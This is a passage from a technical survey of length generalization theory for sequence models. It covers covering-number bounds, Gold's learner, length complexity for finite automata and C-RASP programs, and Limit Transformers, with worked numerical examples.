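An average of t terms cannot change by more than the largest change in any term, so the sequence length does not appear. For the same reason, the result extends to deep sets that average their codes, but not to those that sum them.

Ahuja and Mansouri then use the fact that a composition of Lipschitz functions is Lipschitz, with a constant found by multiplying the individual constants. This step requires ψ to be Lipschitz in its inputs as well. If each block can double a difference in its input, a change in the first of ten blocks can grow by a factor of 2⁹, or 512, before it reaches the output. Each further block can double L. With 100 parameters, this multiplies the upper bound on the cover's size by 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰, even before counting the new block's own parameters. If each block instead halves differences in its input, L stays bounded however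 many blocks there are.

*Learning Theory of Transformers* (2026) gives explicit constants for a class of two-layer transformers. The logarithm of the covering number is at most the number of parameters times

log(1,224,256 · P⁴ · D²² · W²⁶ / η),

where P is the sequence length, D the embedding dimension and W the largest allowed size of a parameter. Doubling W multiplies the number inside the logarithm by 2²⁶, about 67 million. The factor P⁴ makes the bound grow with sequence length, so it doesn't provide the single cover for all lengths that Theorem 8 needs.

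### Sequence length in place of sample size

Ahuja and Mansouri compare Theorem 8 with the basic result of PAC (probably approximately correct) learning, the classical theory behind the sample bounds given earlier. In PAC learning, a large enough sample guarantees a small error on the training distribution if the capacity of the class is bounded. Theorem 8 guarantees a small error at all lengths if the cover is finite and the training sequences are long enough. In both cases, enough data rules out every function that is too far from the true one.

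The analogy does not extend to how much data is enough. For 10³³⁰ functions, with ε and δ both 0.01, the classical bound for finite classes requires about 76,000 examples, because each new example has a minimum chance of exposing a bad function. Increasing the training length by one carries no such minimum chance. The set of accepted functions might stay the same from length 10 to length one million and only then shrink. A finite cover limits how many times the set can shrink, but not how much the training length can grow between one shrinkage and the next. The classical bound also holds for every input distribution and every true function in the class, while T₀ depends on both.

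In practice, a learner needs enough sequences as well as long enough ones. Ahuja and Mansouri show that the same cover also bounds the Rademacher complexity of the class, a measure of how well its functions can fit random signs. The bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the cover size and falls as the number of sequences increases. A finite sample can therefore be enough to estimate the errors up to length T, but it doesn't help determine whether T is long enough.

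### Recurrent models and the running sum

State-space models and recurrent networks update a state at every step instead of taking an average, so a small difference in parameters could build up over a long sequence. Ahuja and Mansouri prevent this by requiring each update to shrink existing differences. Take the recurrent update sₜ = σ(Λsₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ), with bounded tokens and bounded B. Let σ have Lipschitz constant ℓ, and let the norm of Λ be at most λ, with ℓλ < 1. If Δₜ is the distance between the states of two models on the same sequence, then

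Δₜ ≤ ℓλ·Δₜ₋₁ + α,

where α is proportional to the difference between their parameters. Applying this repeatedly gives Δₜ ≤ α/(1 − ℓλ) at every length. For state-space models, σ is the identity and ℓ is 1, so the condition is λ < 1.

For recurrent networks, Ahuja and Mansouri also assume σ(0) = 0, which excludes the sigmoid from Theorem 6. They need this assumption only to keep the state bounded, which the sigmoid does anyway. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼, so the argument works for sigmoid networks if the norm of Λ is at most some fixed value below 4.

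Longer memory requires a larger cover. In a state-space model with a scalar state, B = 1 and every token equal to 1, the state approaches 1/(1 − λ). Its sensitivity to λ approaches 1/(1 − λ)², which is 4 for λ = 0.5, 100 for λ = 0.9 and 10,000 for λ = 0.99.

The running sum sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + xₜ has a recurrence factor of 1, so it violates the condition. The table compares it with a model whose factor is 0.999, again with every token equal to 1.

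| Length | State with factor 1 | State with factor 0.999 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.96 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.2 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 632 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

The difference grows without limit, so no constant L works for all lengths. Yet Theorem 5, the structured result for state-space models, allows a running sum, because it only requires Λ to be invertible. The theorem doesn't require nearby parameters to give nearby outputs, because exact labels on two-token sequences determine the recurrence factor. On the sequence (1, 1), the factor 0.999 gives 1.999 instead of 2, so an exact learner rejects it. A learner that tolerates an error of 0.001 could accept it and be wrong by 368 at length 1,000.

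Theorem 5 also requires a first token that can take every real value, whereas the contraction argument for Theorem 8 requires bounded tokens. So although Theorem 8 allows many blocks and more general output maps, it doesn't include Theorem 5 as a special case.

### What happens when the training support is fixed

As the threshold rules showed, low capacity alone does not guarantee out-of-distribution generalization. Even a class with only two functions can fail. Suppose the functions are f(x) = x and h, which equals x up to 1 and 2x − 1 above 1. If all training inputs lie between 0 and 1, both functions fit any amount of data, but at x = 3 their values are 3 and 5. The only smaller class that contains f is f by itself, and with that class there is nothing to learn.

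Theorems 7 and 8 depend on longer training sequences. If T is large enough, training covers every test length, including any length at which two functions differ. For the functions f and h above, the equivalent would be to widen the range of training inputs to include values above 1.

Increasing T only adds longer sequences from the same source. In the multiplication example, the first two numbers come from the diamond at every length, so no training sequence begins with (0.9, 0.9). A function that gives a wrong product only for sequences that begin in a corner fits the training data at every T. So Theorems 7 and 8 give no guarantee for new combinations, even when the class has only two members.

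### Errors that grow with distance

For fixed-size inputs, limits on smoothness give a weaker guarantee, in which the possible error depends on how far a test input is from the training data. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) uses the basic argument. Suppose the learned function h and the true function f are Lipschitz in their input, with constants B_h and B_f, and differ by at most ε at every training input. If the nearest training input is at distance r from a test input x, then

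|h(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε + (B_h + B_f)·r.

If both constants are 2 and the functions agree exactly between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.4 at x = 1.1 and 4 at x = 2. Errors this large can occur if f rises with slope 2 beyond 1 while h falls with slope 2. More data between 0 and 1 would not help. The paper avoids this problem by assuming that every possible input is within r of at least one of a finite set of training inputs.

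Limits on higher derivatives can give tighter bounds near the support. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) assumes that the derivatives of order q stay within the same range outside the support as inside it. A Taylor expansion then gives upper and lower limits for f(x), with an uncertain term proportional to r^q/q!. For example, let f(x) = x² with data between 0 and 1. With q = 1, the slopes in the data range from 0 to 2, so the limits at x = 2 are 1 and 3. The true value, 4, is outside these limits because the slope keeps rising beyond 1, which violates the assumption. With q = 2, both limits equal 4 because the second derivative is 2 everywhere. The data between 0 and 1 cannot confirm that either assumption holds beyond 1.

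Polynomials of limited degree form a more restricted class, in which a function's exact values on any interval determine it everywhere. But small errors on the interval can grow quickly outside it. The degree-10 Chebyshev polynomial stays between −1 and 1 for inputs from −1 to 1, then reaches about 42 at 1.1 and 262,087 at 2. A learned polynomial of degree 10 can therefore be within 0.01 of the true one on that interval but wrong by about 0.42 at 1.1 and 2,600 at 2.

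*Optimal Extrapolation Bounds for Sparse Fourier Sums* (2026) finds similar growth for sums of k waves. For training inputs between −1 and 1, the bound on the squared error up to a distance δ outside the interval includes the factor e^(Ck√δ), where C is a constant. The error stays within a constant factor only up to a δ of about 1/k², or 0.0001 for 100 waves. Once k√δ grows faster than log k, any guarantee that uses only the error inside the interval must allow the error to increase by a factor that grows faster than any power of k.

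Bounds can grow more slowly for other models. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) proves an upper bound that grows as a power of the distance between the training region and a phase transition. Its second bound, for models built from a fixed set of random waves, doesn't depend on that distance. This is plausible because a sum of waves never exceeds the sum of their amplitudes. Neither bound requires labels from the new region.

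For smooth functions of many variables, *Into the danger zone* (2026) finds a trade-off between how fast the error falls and how stable the method is. Outside the training support, the error can fall exponentially, as it does inside, but the method is then exponentially unstable. A stable method keeps the slower, algebraic rate possible inside the support. These bounds hold for every test distribution in a chosen region, even one whose inputs all lie outside the training support.

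Wang, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for OOD Robustness in Transformers using Gevrey Classes*, propose a bound on the test error of transformers. They measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance s, the average distance that inputs must move to turn the training distribution into the test distribution. Their bound has a term for the training error, a term proportional to s² that depends on the slope of the target, and a term for the model that vanishes faster than any power of s as s shrinks. The bound fails when the target is always 0, the model is F(x) = x, every training input is 0 and every test input is s. The first two terms are then zero, but the squared test error is s², which is larger than the third term when s is small.

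Wang and colleagues' experiments do suggest that errors grow with distance. In one of them, a model learned to average four numbers and square the result. The training numbers all had fractional parts below 0.5, and the test numbers all had fractional parts of at least 0.5. The loss rose as the range of the test numbers was shifted upwards. They compare the results with their theoretical curves, but chose the constants in these curves to show the expected shape, so the match is weak evidence for the bound.

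### Covering bounds for transformers

Researchers have also bounded the covering numbers of transformers with softmax attention and several blocks, mainly to find out how many training sequences a learner needs. Trauger and Tewari distinguish two types of bound. Parameter-counting bounds, such as (2c√d/η)^d, are proportional to the number of parameters and depend only logarithmically on the size of the weights. In the earlier calculation, raising L from 10 to 1,000 only raises the logarithm of the cover size from about 760 to 1,220. Norm-based bounds are proportional to the norms of the weights and depend only logarithmically on the dimensions, so they can be useful for models with far more parameters than training examples. But depth can make them very large. In Trauger and Tewari's bound for several blocks, the logarithm of the covering number contains a product of norms raised to a power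 proportional to the depth.

Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, reduce the effect of depth on their bound by using the rank of the weight matrices, the number of independent directions in their output. Suppose a model has 12 blocks, a width of 768 and matrices of rank 64, and each block can double differences in its input. Without constants and logarithms, their bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss is 768/√m for m training sequences. Under the same restrictions, Trauger and Tewari's bound is about 10⁹/√m in the worst case. The first bound falls to 1 at about 590,000 sequences and the second at about 10¹⁸.

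Sakai and Imaizumi also calculated the main factors for small trained BERT language models. Their factor grew more slowly with depth and width than a norm-based one, and the rank-based version gave the lowest value for every matrix. However, they expect the complete bounds to be too large to be informative at this size, partly because the constants may be large. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) improves the dependence on sample size. With a suitable cover, its bound on the excess risk falls like 1/m instead of 1/√m, so a hundred times more data reduces it by a factor of about 100 instead of 10.

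All of these bounds assume that test sequences come from the training distribution, so none of them covers longer sequences.

The covers behind these bounds can still help with length generalization if they don't depend on sequence length. Softmax attention makes this possible because its weights add up to one. If a change in parameters alters every attention score by at most 0.01, each softmax weight changes by at most about 2%, however many tokens there are. *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré, 2026) uses this stability to construct a cover for one-block softmax transformers with bounded weights. For p parameters, the logarithm of the cover's size grows like p·log(p/ε) and does not depend on sequence length. If the true function is also a transformer of this kind, the proof of Theorem 8 gives a finite threshold, as Ahuja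 and Mansouri conjectured for softmax attention.

Furuya and colleagues instead use the cover to bound the error on new sequences from the training distribution, and their theorem does not require the true function to be a transformer. In their setting, longer sequences sample a fixed period more finely, such as a day's temperatures measured every minute instead of every hour. They assume that tokens change gradually along the sequence, which fits many physical measurements but not the text embeddings they examined. Their error bound also falls very slowly as the number of training sequences grows. For tokens with two coordinates and the theorem's smoothness parameter set to 1, going from a million training sequences to a trillion lowers the bound by only about 11%.

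## How long the training sequences must be

Theorems 7 and 8 show that a finite threshold length T₀ exists but give no estimate of it. E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) has the same limitation. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li start from Gold's result and work out how the required length depends on the complexity of the true function. The functions they study take a string of zeros and ones and return "yes" or "no".

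### Gold's learner

A computer lists the functions in the class in a fixed order, and Gold's learner returns the first one that correctly labels every string of length up to T. Suppose the true function is fifth on the list. Each of the four functions before it differs from it on some string, and the shortest such strings have lengths 3, 40, 7 and 900. Once T reaches 900, the learner has rejected all four and returns the fifth function, which also labels all longer strings correctly.

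Like the proof of Theorem 7, this argument eliminates finitely many functions. But the class can be infinite, because the argument only has to eliminate the functions listed before the true one. For example, consider the class that contains the true sum and a wrong version for every whole-number cutoff. This class has no threshold if the learner may return any function that fits, but a learner that starts by testing the true sum returns it at every T.

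As Chen and colleagues restate it, Gold's result holds for every class whose functions a computer can list as programs that always halt. Such classes include finite automata and context-free grammars (both explained below), as well as transformers with fixed numerical precision, with or without chain of thought.

The result depends on having both kinds of label. A language is the set of strings that a function accepts. Gold also proved that a learner given only "yes" strings cannot identify every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) attributes this to over-generalization: if the learner guesses a language that is too large, no "yes" string will contradict the guess. If the learner also receives "no" strings, one of them will eventually contradict it.

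Gold's theorem guarantees only that the learner eventually succeeds, and the learner cannot detect from the data when it has. In the example, it returns the same wrong function at every training length from 40 to 899. The theorem also predicts success on far more tasks than transformers master in practice. Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons: gradient descent works differently from Gold's learner, and the required length may be so large that even a perfect learner would seem to fail in every experiment.

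The length of training sequences can matter more than model size. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2021 in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers could generalize to 60 digits.

### Length complexity and the best possible learner

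Chen and colleagues estimate the required length by assigning a complexity to every description of a function, such as the number of states of an automaton or the length of a program. They require that only finitely many descriptions have complexity c or less, and define the complexity of a function as that of its simplest description. The length complexity N(c) is the smallest n such that any two different functions of complexity at most c differ on some string of length at most n. N(c) is finite because there are only finitely many pairs of such functions.

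N(c) is a threshold length that depends on the complexity c. If T is at least N(c), only one function of complexity c or less fits the labels of all strings up to length T.

The minimum-complexity interpolator is Gold's learner with its list sorted by complexity, so it returns the simplest description that fits all the training data. When complexity means program length, this is the minimum description length method from statistics. Chen and colleagues prove that the interpolator identifies every function of complexity at most c once T reaches N(c), and that no learner can do this with shorter strings.

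The proof that no learner does better resembles the "f plus a constant" argument. If T is less than N(c), two different functions of complexity at most c give the same labels up to length T. Any learner receives the same data for both functions and returns the same answer, so it is wrong for at least one.

Suppose T equals N(c). The true function fits the data and has complexity at most c, so the interpolator returns a function of complexity at most c. Every wrong function within that bound mislabels some training string, so the interpolator returns the true function, even without being given c.

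The interpolator is optimal only in the worst case over all functions of complexity at most c. A learner that always guesses the function "more ones than zeros" needs no data if that is the true function, but it is wrong whenever the true function is a different one.

### Finite automata

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of n states. The current state and the next symbol determine the next state, and the automaton accepts the string if it ends in one of the states marked "yes". Chen and colleagues show that training strings of length up to 2n − 2 are enough to identify any automaton with n states.

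For n = 2, this length is 2. One two-state automaton accepts strings with an odd number of 1s, and another accepts strings with at least one 1. Both reject the empty string and 0, and both accept 1, so training strings of length up to 1 cannot distinguish them. They first differ on 11, which only the second accepts.

The proof for general n starts from an automaton with no redundant states, so for any two states, some continuation (a further string of symbols) leads to "yes" from one and "no" from the other. The empty continuation separates the states into two groups, those marked "yes" and the rest. Allowing one more symbol either splits a group or leaves all groups unchanged. If the groups are unchanged, each symbol takes any two states that share a group to states that also share a group, so longer continuations cannot split them either. Since no state is redundant, the groups must keep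 splitting until every state is alone. Starting from two groups, this takes at most n − 2 symbols.

Each state can be reached by a string of at most n − 1 symbols. To find out where the next symbol leads, the learner needs that symbol and then a continuation of up to n − 2 symbols that identifies the new state. The total length is at most (n − 1) + 1 + (n − 2) = 2n − 2. In the two-state example, the string 1 leads to the "yes" state, and the label of 11 shows whether a second 1 leads back to the "no" state.

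The two-state example extends to every n above 2, so the bound is exact. For n = 10, suppose one automaton accepts strings in which the number of ones ends in the digit 9, and another accepts strings in which it is a positive multiple of 9. Both accept strings with nine ones, and the shortest string on which they differ consists of 18 ones.

There are about 10²³ ways to fill in the table of a ten-state automaton, yet strings of length 18 are enough to identify the right function. Here too, the number of functions in the class is a poor guide to the required length.

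### When a computable bound exists

A computer can easily evaluate 2n − 2. Chen and colleagues use the term "non-asymptotic length generalization" for classes in which N(c) has a computable upper bound. They prove that such a bound exists exactly when a computer can always decide whether two descriptions define the same function.

Suppose first that there is a computable bound. A computer can then check whether two descriptions define the same function by evaluating the bound at the higher of their two complexities and testing both functions on all strings up to that length. If the functions agree on all these strings, they are the same, because two different functions of at most this complexity would disagree on at least one of them.

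Suppose instead that a computer can decide whether two descriptions are equivalent. To find N(c), it goes through all pairs of descriptions with complexity at most c. For each pair that defines different functions, it tests longer and longer strings until the two disagree. N(c) is the greatest length at which any of these searches ends. Without a way to decide equivalence, the computer would also have to take pairs that define the same function and search for a string on which they disagree, and that search would never end.

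If the learner knows an upper limit on c, a computable bound also lets it tell when it has succeeded, which Gold's learner cannot do. It evaluates the bound, waits for training strings of that length, and returns an answer that is certain to be correct. Chen and colleagues prove that only classes with a computable bound allow this.

Context-free grammars, which generate strings by applying replacement rules, have no such bound. For example, the rules S → 0S1 and S → 01 generate 01, 0011, 000111 and so on. Baker and Book proved in 1974 that no algorithm can decide whether two context-free grammars generate the same strings, even if every rule has at most one replaceable symbol on its right-hand side. N(c) is still finite for every c, and Gold's learner eventually finds a correct grammar. But for any formula that a computer can evaluate, even 2 to the power 2ᶜ, N(c) is larger at some c.

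This result concerns the worst case at each level of complexity. Many pairs of grammars differ on very short strings, but there is no general way to calculate how long the strings must be to distinguish every pair.

### C-RASP

For transformers, Chen and colleagues use C-RASP, a small programming language that Yang and Chiang (2024) designed in *Counting Like Transformers* to describe functions that transformers can compute. A program is a list of operations, each producing a value at every position of the string. An operation can check which symbol is at a position, count the positions so far at which some condition holds, add, subtract or compare counts, or combine conditions with "and" and "not". The program accepts a string if its last operation is true at the string's last position.

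This program computes majority, meaning that it accepts strings with more ones than zeros:

1. ones(i) = number of positions up to i that contain a 1
2. zeros(i) = number of positions up to i that contain a 0
3. majority(i) = ones(i) > zeros(i)

On the string 10110, it produces these values:

| Position | Symbol | ones | zeros | majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | true |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | false |
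| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | true |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | true |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | true |

The last value is true, so the program accepts the string.

A program's number of layers is how deeply its counts are nested. Majority has one layer, and a program that counts the positions at which majority is true has two. Yang and Chiang also give a two-layer program for checking that brackets match. It counts the positions at which there have been more closing than opening brackets so far, and accepts if this count is zero and the string contains equal numbers of each.

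Transformers can count because attention with equal weights averages over the positions so far, which gives a count divided by the number of positions. The division doesn't affect a comparison such as ones > zeros, since it applies to both sides. Yang and Chiang prove that a transformer with softmax attention and no position encoding can run any C-RASP program on inputs of any length. They also show how to translate any transformer with fixed-precision numbers into C-RASP. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard formalism for studying what decoder-only transformers can do.

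In Xinting Huang and colleagues' 2024 framework, an idealized learner generalizes to longer inputs on functions that C-RASP can express. Yang and colleagues point out that this guarantee, like Gold's, holds only in the limit. Chen and colleagues give specific bounds on the training length for two restricted classes of programs.

### One layer

The one-layer programs in this analysis accept a string of length t with u ones if

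a·u > b·t + d,

where a, b and d are whole numbers between −p and p, and a is positive. The complexity of a program is its precision, the largest absolute value among the three numbers. Majority is 2u > t, which has precision 2. Chen and colleagues prove that training strings of length up to 3p² are enough to identify any program of precision at most p.

The proof is geometric. The program's answer depends only on t and u, so each string can be plotted as the point (t, u). The program accepts the points above the line with slope b/a and vertical intercept d/a. Two programs therefore disagree on the strings whose points lie between their lines.

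If the slopes are different fractions with denominators of at most p, they differ by at least 1/p². The vertical gap between the lines eventually grows by at least 1 for every p² steps to the right. Once the gap reaches 1, a whole number always lies between the lines, which gives a number of ones on which the programs disagree. The lines can start at different heights, so they may first approach each other and cross, which raises the length from p² to 3p². If the slopes are equal and only the starting heights differ, a length of about 3p is enough.

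The quadratic bound can be improved. Suppose both slopes are between 0 and 1, and let m(t) be the smallest number of ones that a program accepts at length t. Adding a to the length raises m by b, so the steps from m(t) to m(t + 1) repeat with period a. Two sequences with periods of at most p that agree on 2p − 1 consecutive steps agree forever. Beyond length p, m(t) is between 1 and t, so the training labels determine it. Two programs that agree on all strings up to length 3p therefore agree on all longer strings.

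The required length must grow at least in proportion to p. For example, the programs 2u > t and 99u > 50t agree on all strings of up to 98 symbols but disagree on strings of length 99 with 50 ones. The precision p here is 99, so 3p is 297 and 3p² is 29,403.

### A restricted class with two layers

In the two-layer class, the first layer has K heads. Each head i has a threshold bᵢ/aᵢ, and it is on at a position if the fraction of ones so far is above this threshold. The second layer counts the positions at which each head is on. If cᵢ is this count for head i, the program accepts a string of length t when

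λ₁c₁ + … + λ_K·c_K > z·t.

All parameters are integers between −p and p. With one head, a threshold of ½, λ₁ = 2 and z = 1, the program accepts a string if, at more than half of its positions, most of the symbols so far are ones. For example, it accepts 10110, where this holds at four of the five positions.

Chen and colleagues prove that training strings of length p^(O(K)) are enough, meaning at most p^(cK) for some constant c. They do not give c. If it were 1, the bound for a program with p = 10 and K = 5 heads would be about 100,000, and each additional head would multiply it by 10. They have no matching lower bound, but guess that a length of about p^K is necessary as long as K is at most about log p.

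The class has several restrictions:

- The thresholds must all be different and lie strictly between 0 and 1, and K can be at most p².
- z must be positive, and the weights λᵢ must add up to more than z.
- Neither layer has a constant term such as the d in the one-layer programs.

These conditions exclude some very simple functions. On a string of ones, every head is on at every position, so the sum exceeds z·t and the program accepts. Every program in the class therefore accepts the string 1, so none can compute "at least three ones", although a one-layer program with a constant term can. None can check whether brackets match either, because that requires rejecting strings that contain only one kind of bracket.

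Yang and colleagues prove that the class cannot recognize matching brackets even when the nesting depth is limited, and they attribute this to the missing constants. For instance, a program that allows at most four open brackets must compare the difference between two counts with 4. They also show that without these restrictions, two-layer C-RASP has no computable bound.

### Why a short distinguishing string exists

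The proof for two layers again treats strings geometrically, but now the order of the symbols matters. Each string traces a path that moves one step right for every symbol, and one step up as well if the symbol is a 1. Each head corresponds to a line through the origin, and the head is on wherever the path is above that line. The program's answer depends only on the fraction of the path that lies above each line.

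Two different programs, each with K heads, have at most 2K distinct lines between them. To prove the theorem, Chen and colleagues must show that if any path makes the programs disagree, a short path does too. They first replace the paths with continuous curves whose slope is always between 0 and 1. The lines cut each curve into segments, and the lengths of these segments determine the fraction of the curve above each line. For a given order of crossings, the possible segment lengths are the solutions of a set of linear inequalities. These solutions form a polytope, a shape with flat faces such as a polygon or a cube.

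Requiring one program to accept and the other to reject adds two more linear inequalities. These define a smaller polytope, which contains the curves on which the programs disagree. Chen and colleagues show that if the programs disagree on any string, this smaller polytope is nonempty for some order of crossings.

Next, they show that the polytope cannot be extremely thin. All its inequalities have whole-number coefficients of limited size. Each corner solves a system of equations with such coefficients, so its coordinates are fractions with limited denominators. A corner that is not on a given face is therefore at least some minimum distance from that face, just as two different slopes in the one-layer proof differ by at least 1/p². The average of all the corners is then inside the polytope, at least about 1/p^(O(K)) from every face.

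This central point describes a curve on which the programs clearly disagree. A string of length n can follow the curve so closely that the fractions above the lines change only by an amount proportional to 1/n. When n is large enough, this change is smaller than the distance to the nearest face, so the programs also disagree on the string.

The exponent depends on how many segments a curve needs. A simpler version of the proof allows on the order of K² segments and gives a length of p^(O(K²)). The full proof shows that about 4K segments are enough, which reduces the exponent to a multiple of K.

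Chen and colleagues leave open whether this method extends to three layers or to programs with constant terms. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) has since given bounds for several layers by restricting numerical precision instead.

### Complete data and unlimited computation

All these results assume that the learner has the correct label for every string up to length T. There are 2^(T+1) − 1 such strings. Ten-state automata require T = 18, which gives 524,287 strings. For one-layer programs with p = 10, the bound 3p² is 300, which gives about 4 × 10⁹⁰ strings.

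The learner often needs only a small fraction of these strings. A one-layer program's answer depends only on the string's length and number of ones, so one string for each combination is enough, which makes 45,451 strings up to length 300. But a training distribution could still omit the important ones. For example, if it almost never produces strings in which the fraction of ones is close to ½, the learner may be unable to distinguish majority from a program with a slightly different threshold, however long the strings are.

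The learner also has unlimited time to search for the simplest function that fits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this search is intractable in general. Even for automata, finding the smallest one that fits an arbitrary set of labelled strings is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. If the data include every string up to length 2n − 2, the proof shows how to construct the automaton directly, but the amount of data grows exponentially with n.

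Gradient descent does not search for the simplest program, so a trained transformer may need sequences longer than these upper bounds, or may fail to generalize at any training length. The lower limit N(c) holds for every learner, including gradient descent. If T is below N(c), there is some function of complexity at most c that training cannot reliably identify, even with complete data. A transformer could still generalize on many other functions of the same complexity if its bias favours them.

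The definition requires the learned function to be correct on every string of every length, so a single error on a string of a million symbols counts as a failure. Theorem 8, by contrast, allows a small average error at each length. Chen and colleagues leave open how to define a partial form of length generalization, in which a model trained on strings of length 50 might only have to be correct up to length 100.

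## Transformers with two or more layers: which classes have a computable bound

The C-RASP bounds of Chen and colleagues cover one-layer programs and a narrow class with two layers. Practical transformers have many layers and use information about each token's position. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee for softmax transformers with any number of layers. Like Gold's theorem, it ensures success at some finite training length but doesn't give that length. Later work found explicit bounds for some classes of transformers and proved that no algorithm can compute one for other classes.

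### Limit Transformers

The transformers in this framework either have no position encoding or add a learned position vector to each token's vector. With learned vectors, a longer context needs more parameters, so models for 100 and 200 tokens have different parameters even if they perform the same task. No single model with learned vectors can handle every length, because vectors with a fixed number of coordinates and bits can represent only finitely many positions. The true function therefore corresponds to a sequence of transformers, one for each context length n.

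A Limit Transformer is a single mathematical object that stands for such a sequence. It has unlimited context and fixed-precision parameters, and each of its attention scores includes an extra term φ(j, i), which can be any function of the two positions. The guarantee requires two restrictions:

- Periodic: the position vectors repeat after Δ positions.
- Local: φ depends only on the distance between the two positions and is zero beyond some distance τ.

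Such a model can attend to the previous token or to all even positions, but with τ = 10 it cannot use position alone to pick out the token exactly 1,000 places back. Limit Transformers are a finite description of what ordinary transformers compute as they get larger, and nobody trains them.

### A learner that minimizes a penalty

For a context of n tokens, the idealized learner receives the true outputs for all inputs of up to n/2 tokens. It picks a transformer whose penalty is within 1/n of the lowest penalty among all transformers that fit these outputs exactly and perform the same computation wherever the input starts within the context. The penalty adds up the numbers of layers and heads, the number of bits, and the ranks and norms of the weight matrices. It also includes the squares of the parts of the attention scores that depend only on position, summed over all distances.

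This last term matters because short training inputs don't determine the attention scores at longer distances, as with relative positions in one-block models. The term penalizes nonzero scores at those distances, so the guarantee covers only the transformers this learner selects. Ordinary training doesn't include this penalty, but Huang and colleagues show that standard random initialization tends to keep its value bounded in wide models.

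They prove that the true function f has a periodic and local Limit Transformer if and only if the penalty stays bounded as n grows and, from some n onwards, the selected transformers are correct on all inputs of up to n tokens. The proof reduces the problem to a finite class. The penalty doesn't limit the width, so there are infinitely many candidates at each n. But a bounded penalty limits the number, size and precision of a Limit Transformer's parameters, so only finitely many Limit Transformers remain. Most of the proof shows that one distance τ is enough for all of them. The argument for Theorem 7 then applies.

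If f has a suitable Limit Transformer, the learner can generalize to length n even if the training length grows arbitrarily slowly with n, rather than as n/2, provided it grows without limit. If f has no such Limit Transformer, the learner fails infinitely often for some choice of training lengths, though it might still generalize to twice the training length.

The theorem needs limited precision. For example, each number α defines a function that accepts a string if α times its number of ones is at least its number of zeros. The functions with α = 1 and α = 1.001 agree on all strings of up to 2,000 symbols and first differ on strings with 1,000 ones and 1,001 zeros. If α can be any real number, then for every training length, some α greater than 1 gives a function that agrees with the α = 1 function on all training strings, so no training length is enough to identify the true function.

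### Which tasks have a Limit Transformer

Huang and colleagues add periodic and local conditions to C-RASP to find out which tasks qualify. They prove that every program in the extended language has a periodic and local Limit Transformer. Tasks with such programs include majority, matching brackets, sorting, and copying a string without repeated symbols. A program copies such a string by finding the earlier occurrence of the current symbol and returning the symbol that followed it.

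These Limit Transformers cannot copy arbitrary strings. The proof splits an input between two people, one with the first N symbols and the other with the last N. The second person can compute everything the model does in the second half after receiving only C·log N bits from the first, where C depends on the model but not on N. Rounded attention scores sort the earlier positions into a fixed number of groups, and all positions in a group get the same weight, so the first person only needs to send each group's size and the sum of its vectors. Copying an arbitrary N-bit string would require sending all N bits, which is more than C·log N for large N. These transformers cannot do addition either, because adding zero to a number amounts to copying it.

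Parity, which asks whether the number of ones is even, needs a different argument. If a string repeats a single symbol, every comparison between counts has a fixed answer beyond some length, so a program without position functions can't distinguish even from odd lengths. Adding a periodic condition on position lets the program distinguish them, but it still can't compute parity. Huang and colleagues prove this with strings whose ones are so far apart and so evenly spaced that each positional condition has the same answer at all of them.

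### Tests on trained transformers

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Of eight algorithmic tasks, five have a program in the extended language: majority with two symbols, majority with 26, three interleaved majorities, sorting, and copying without repeats. Copying with repeats, parity and addition have none. The transformers with position vectors generalized on the first five tasks but not on the other three. Of 17 formal languages, they generalized on the 13 that have a program and failed on the other four. Standard complexity measures predicted the results less well. For example, the models succeeded on a language of dot-depth 12 and failed on one of dot-depth 2.

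The language of depth 2 contains the strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. A two-state automaton recognizes it, so by the 2n − 2 bound for automata, strings of up to two symbols would identify it among all two-state automata. Training on strings of up to 50 symbols was not enough for the transformers. The required string length therefore depends on the class the learner searches, even when the true function is the same.

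For each task, Huang and colleagues chose the model size and learning rate by accuracy on lengths 51 to 100, among settings that fitted the training lengths perfectly. The successes therefore show what a transformer can do with well-chosen settings, and the failures are more striking because they occurred even with settings chosen this way. The tests stop at three times the training length, so they can't confirm correctness at every length.

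### Reproducing a long input with a short one

The framework leaves open how long the training inputs must be. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) answers this question for Limit Transformers with one or two layers. It looks for a length T such that if two models differ by at most ε on inputs of up to T tokens, they differ by at most a constant times ε on all inputs. The result doesn't require a penalty to choose among the functions that fit, although T depends on the two models.

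The proof uses a simulation argument, which constructs for every long input x an input z of at most T tokens with f(z) ≈ f(x) and g(z) ≈ g(x). Since f and g nearly agree on z, they must also nearly agree on x. For example, if both models depend only on the fraction of ones, ten tokens with three ones can replace a million tokens with 300,000 ones.

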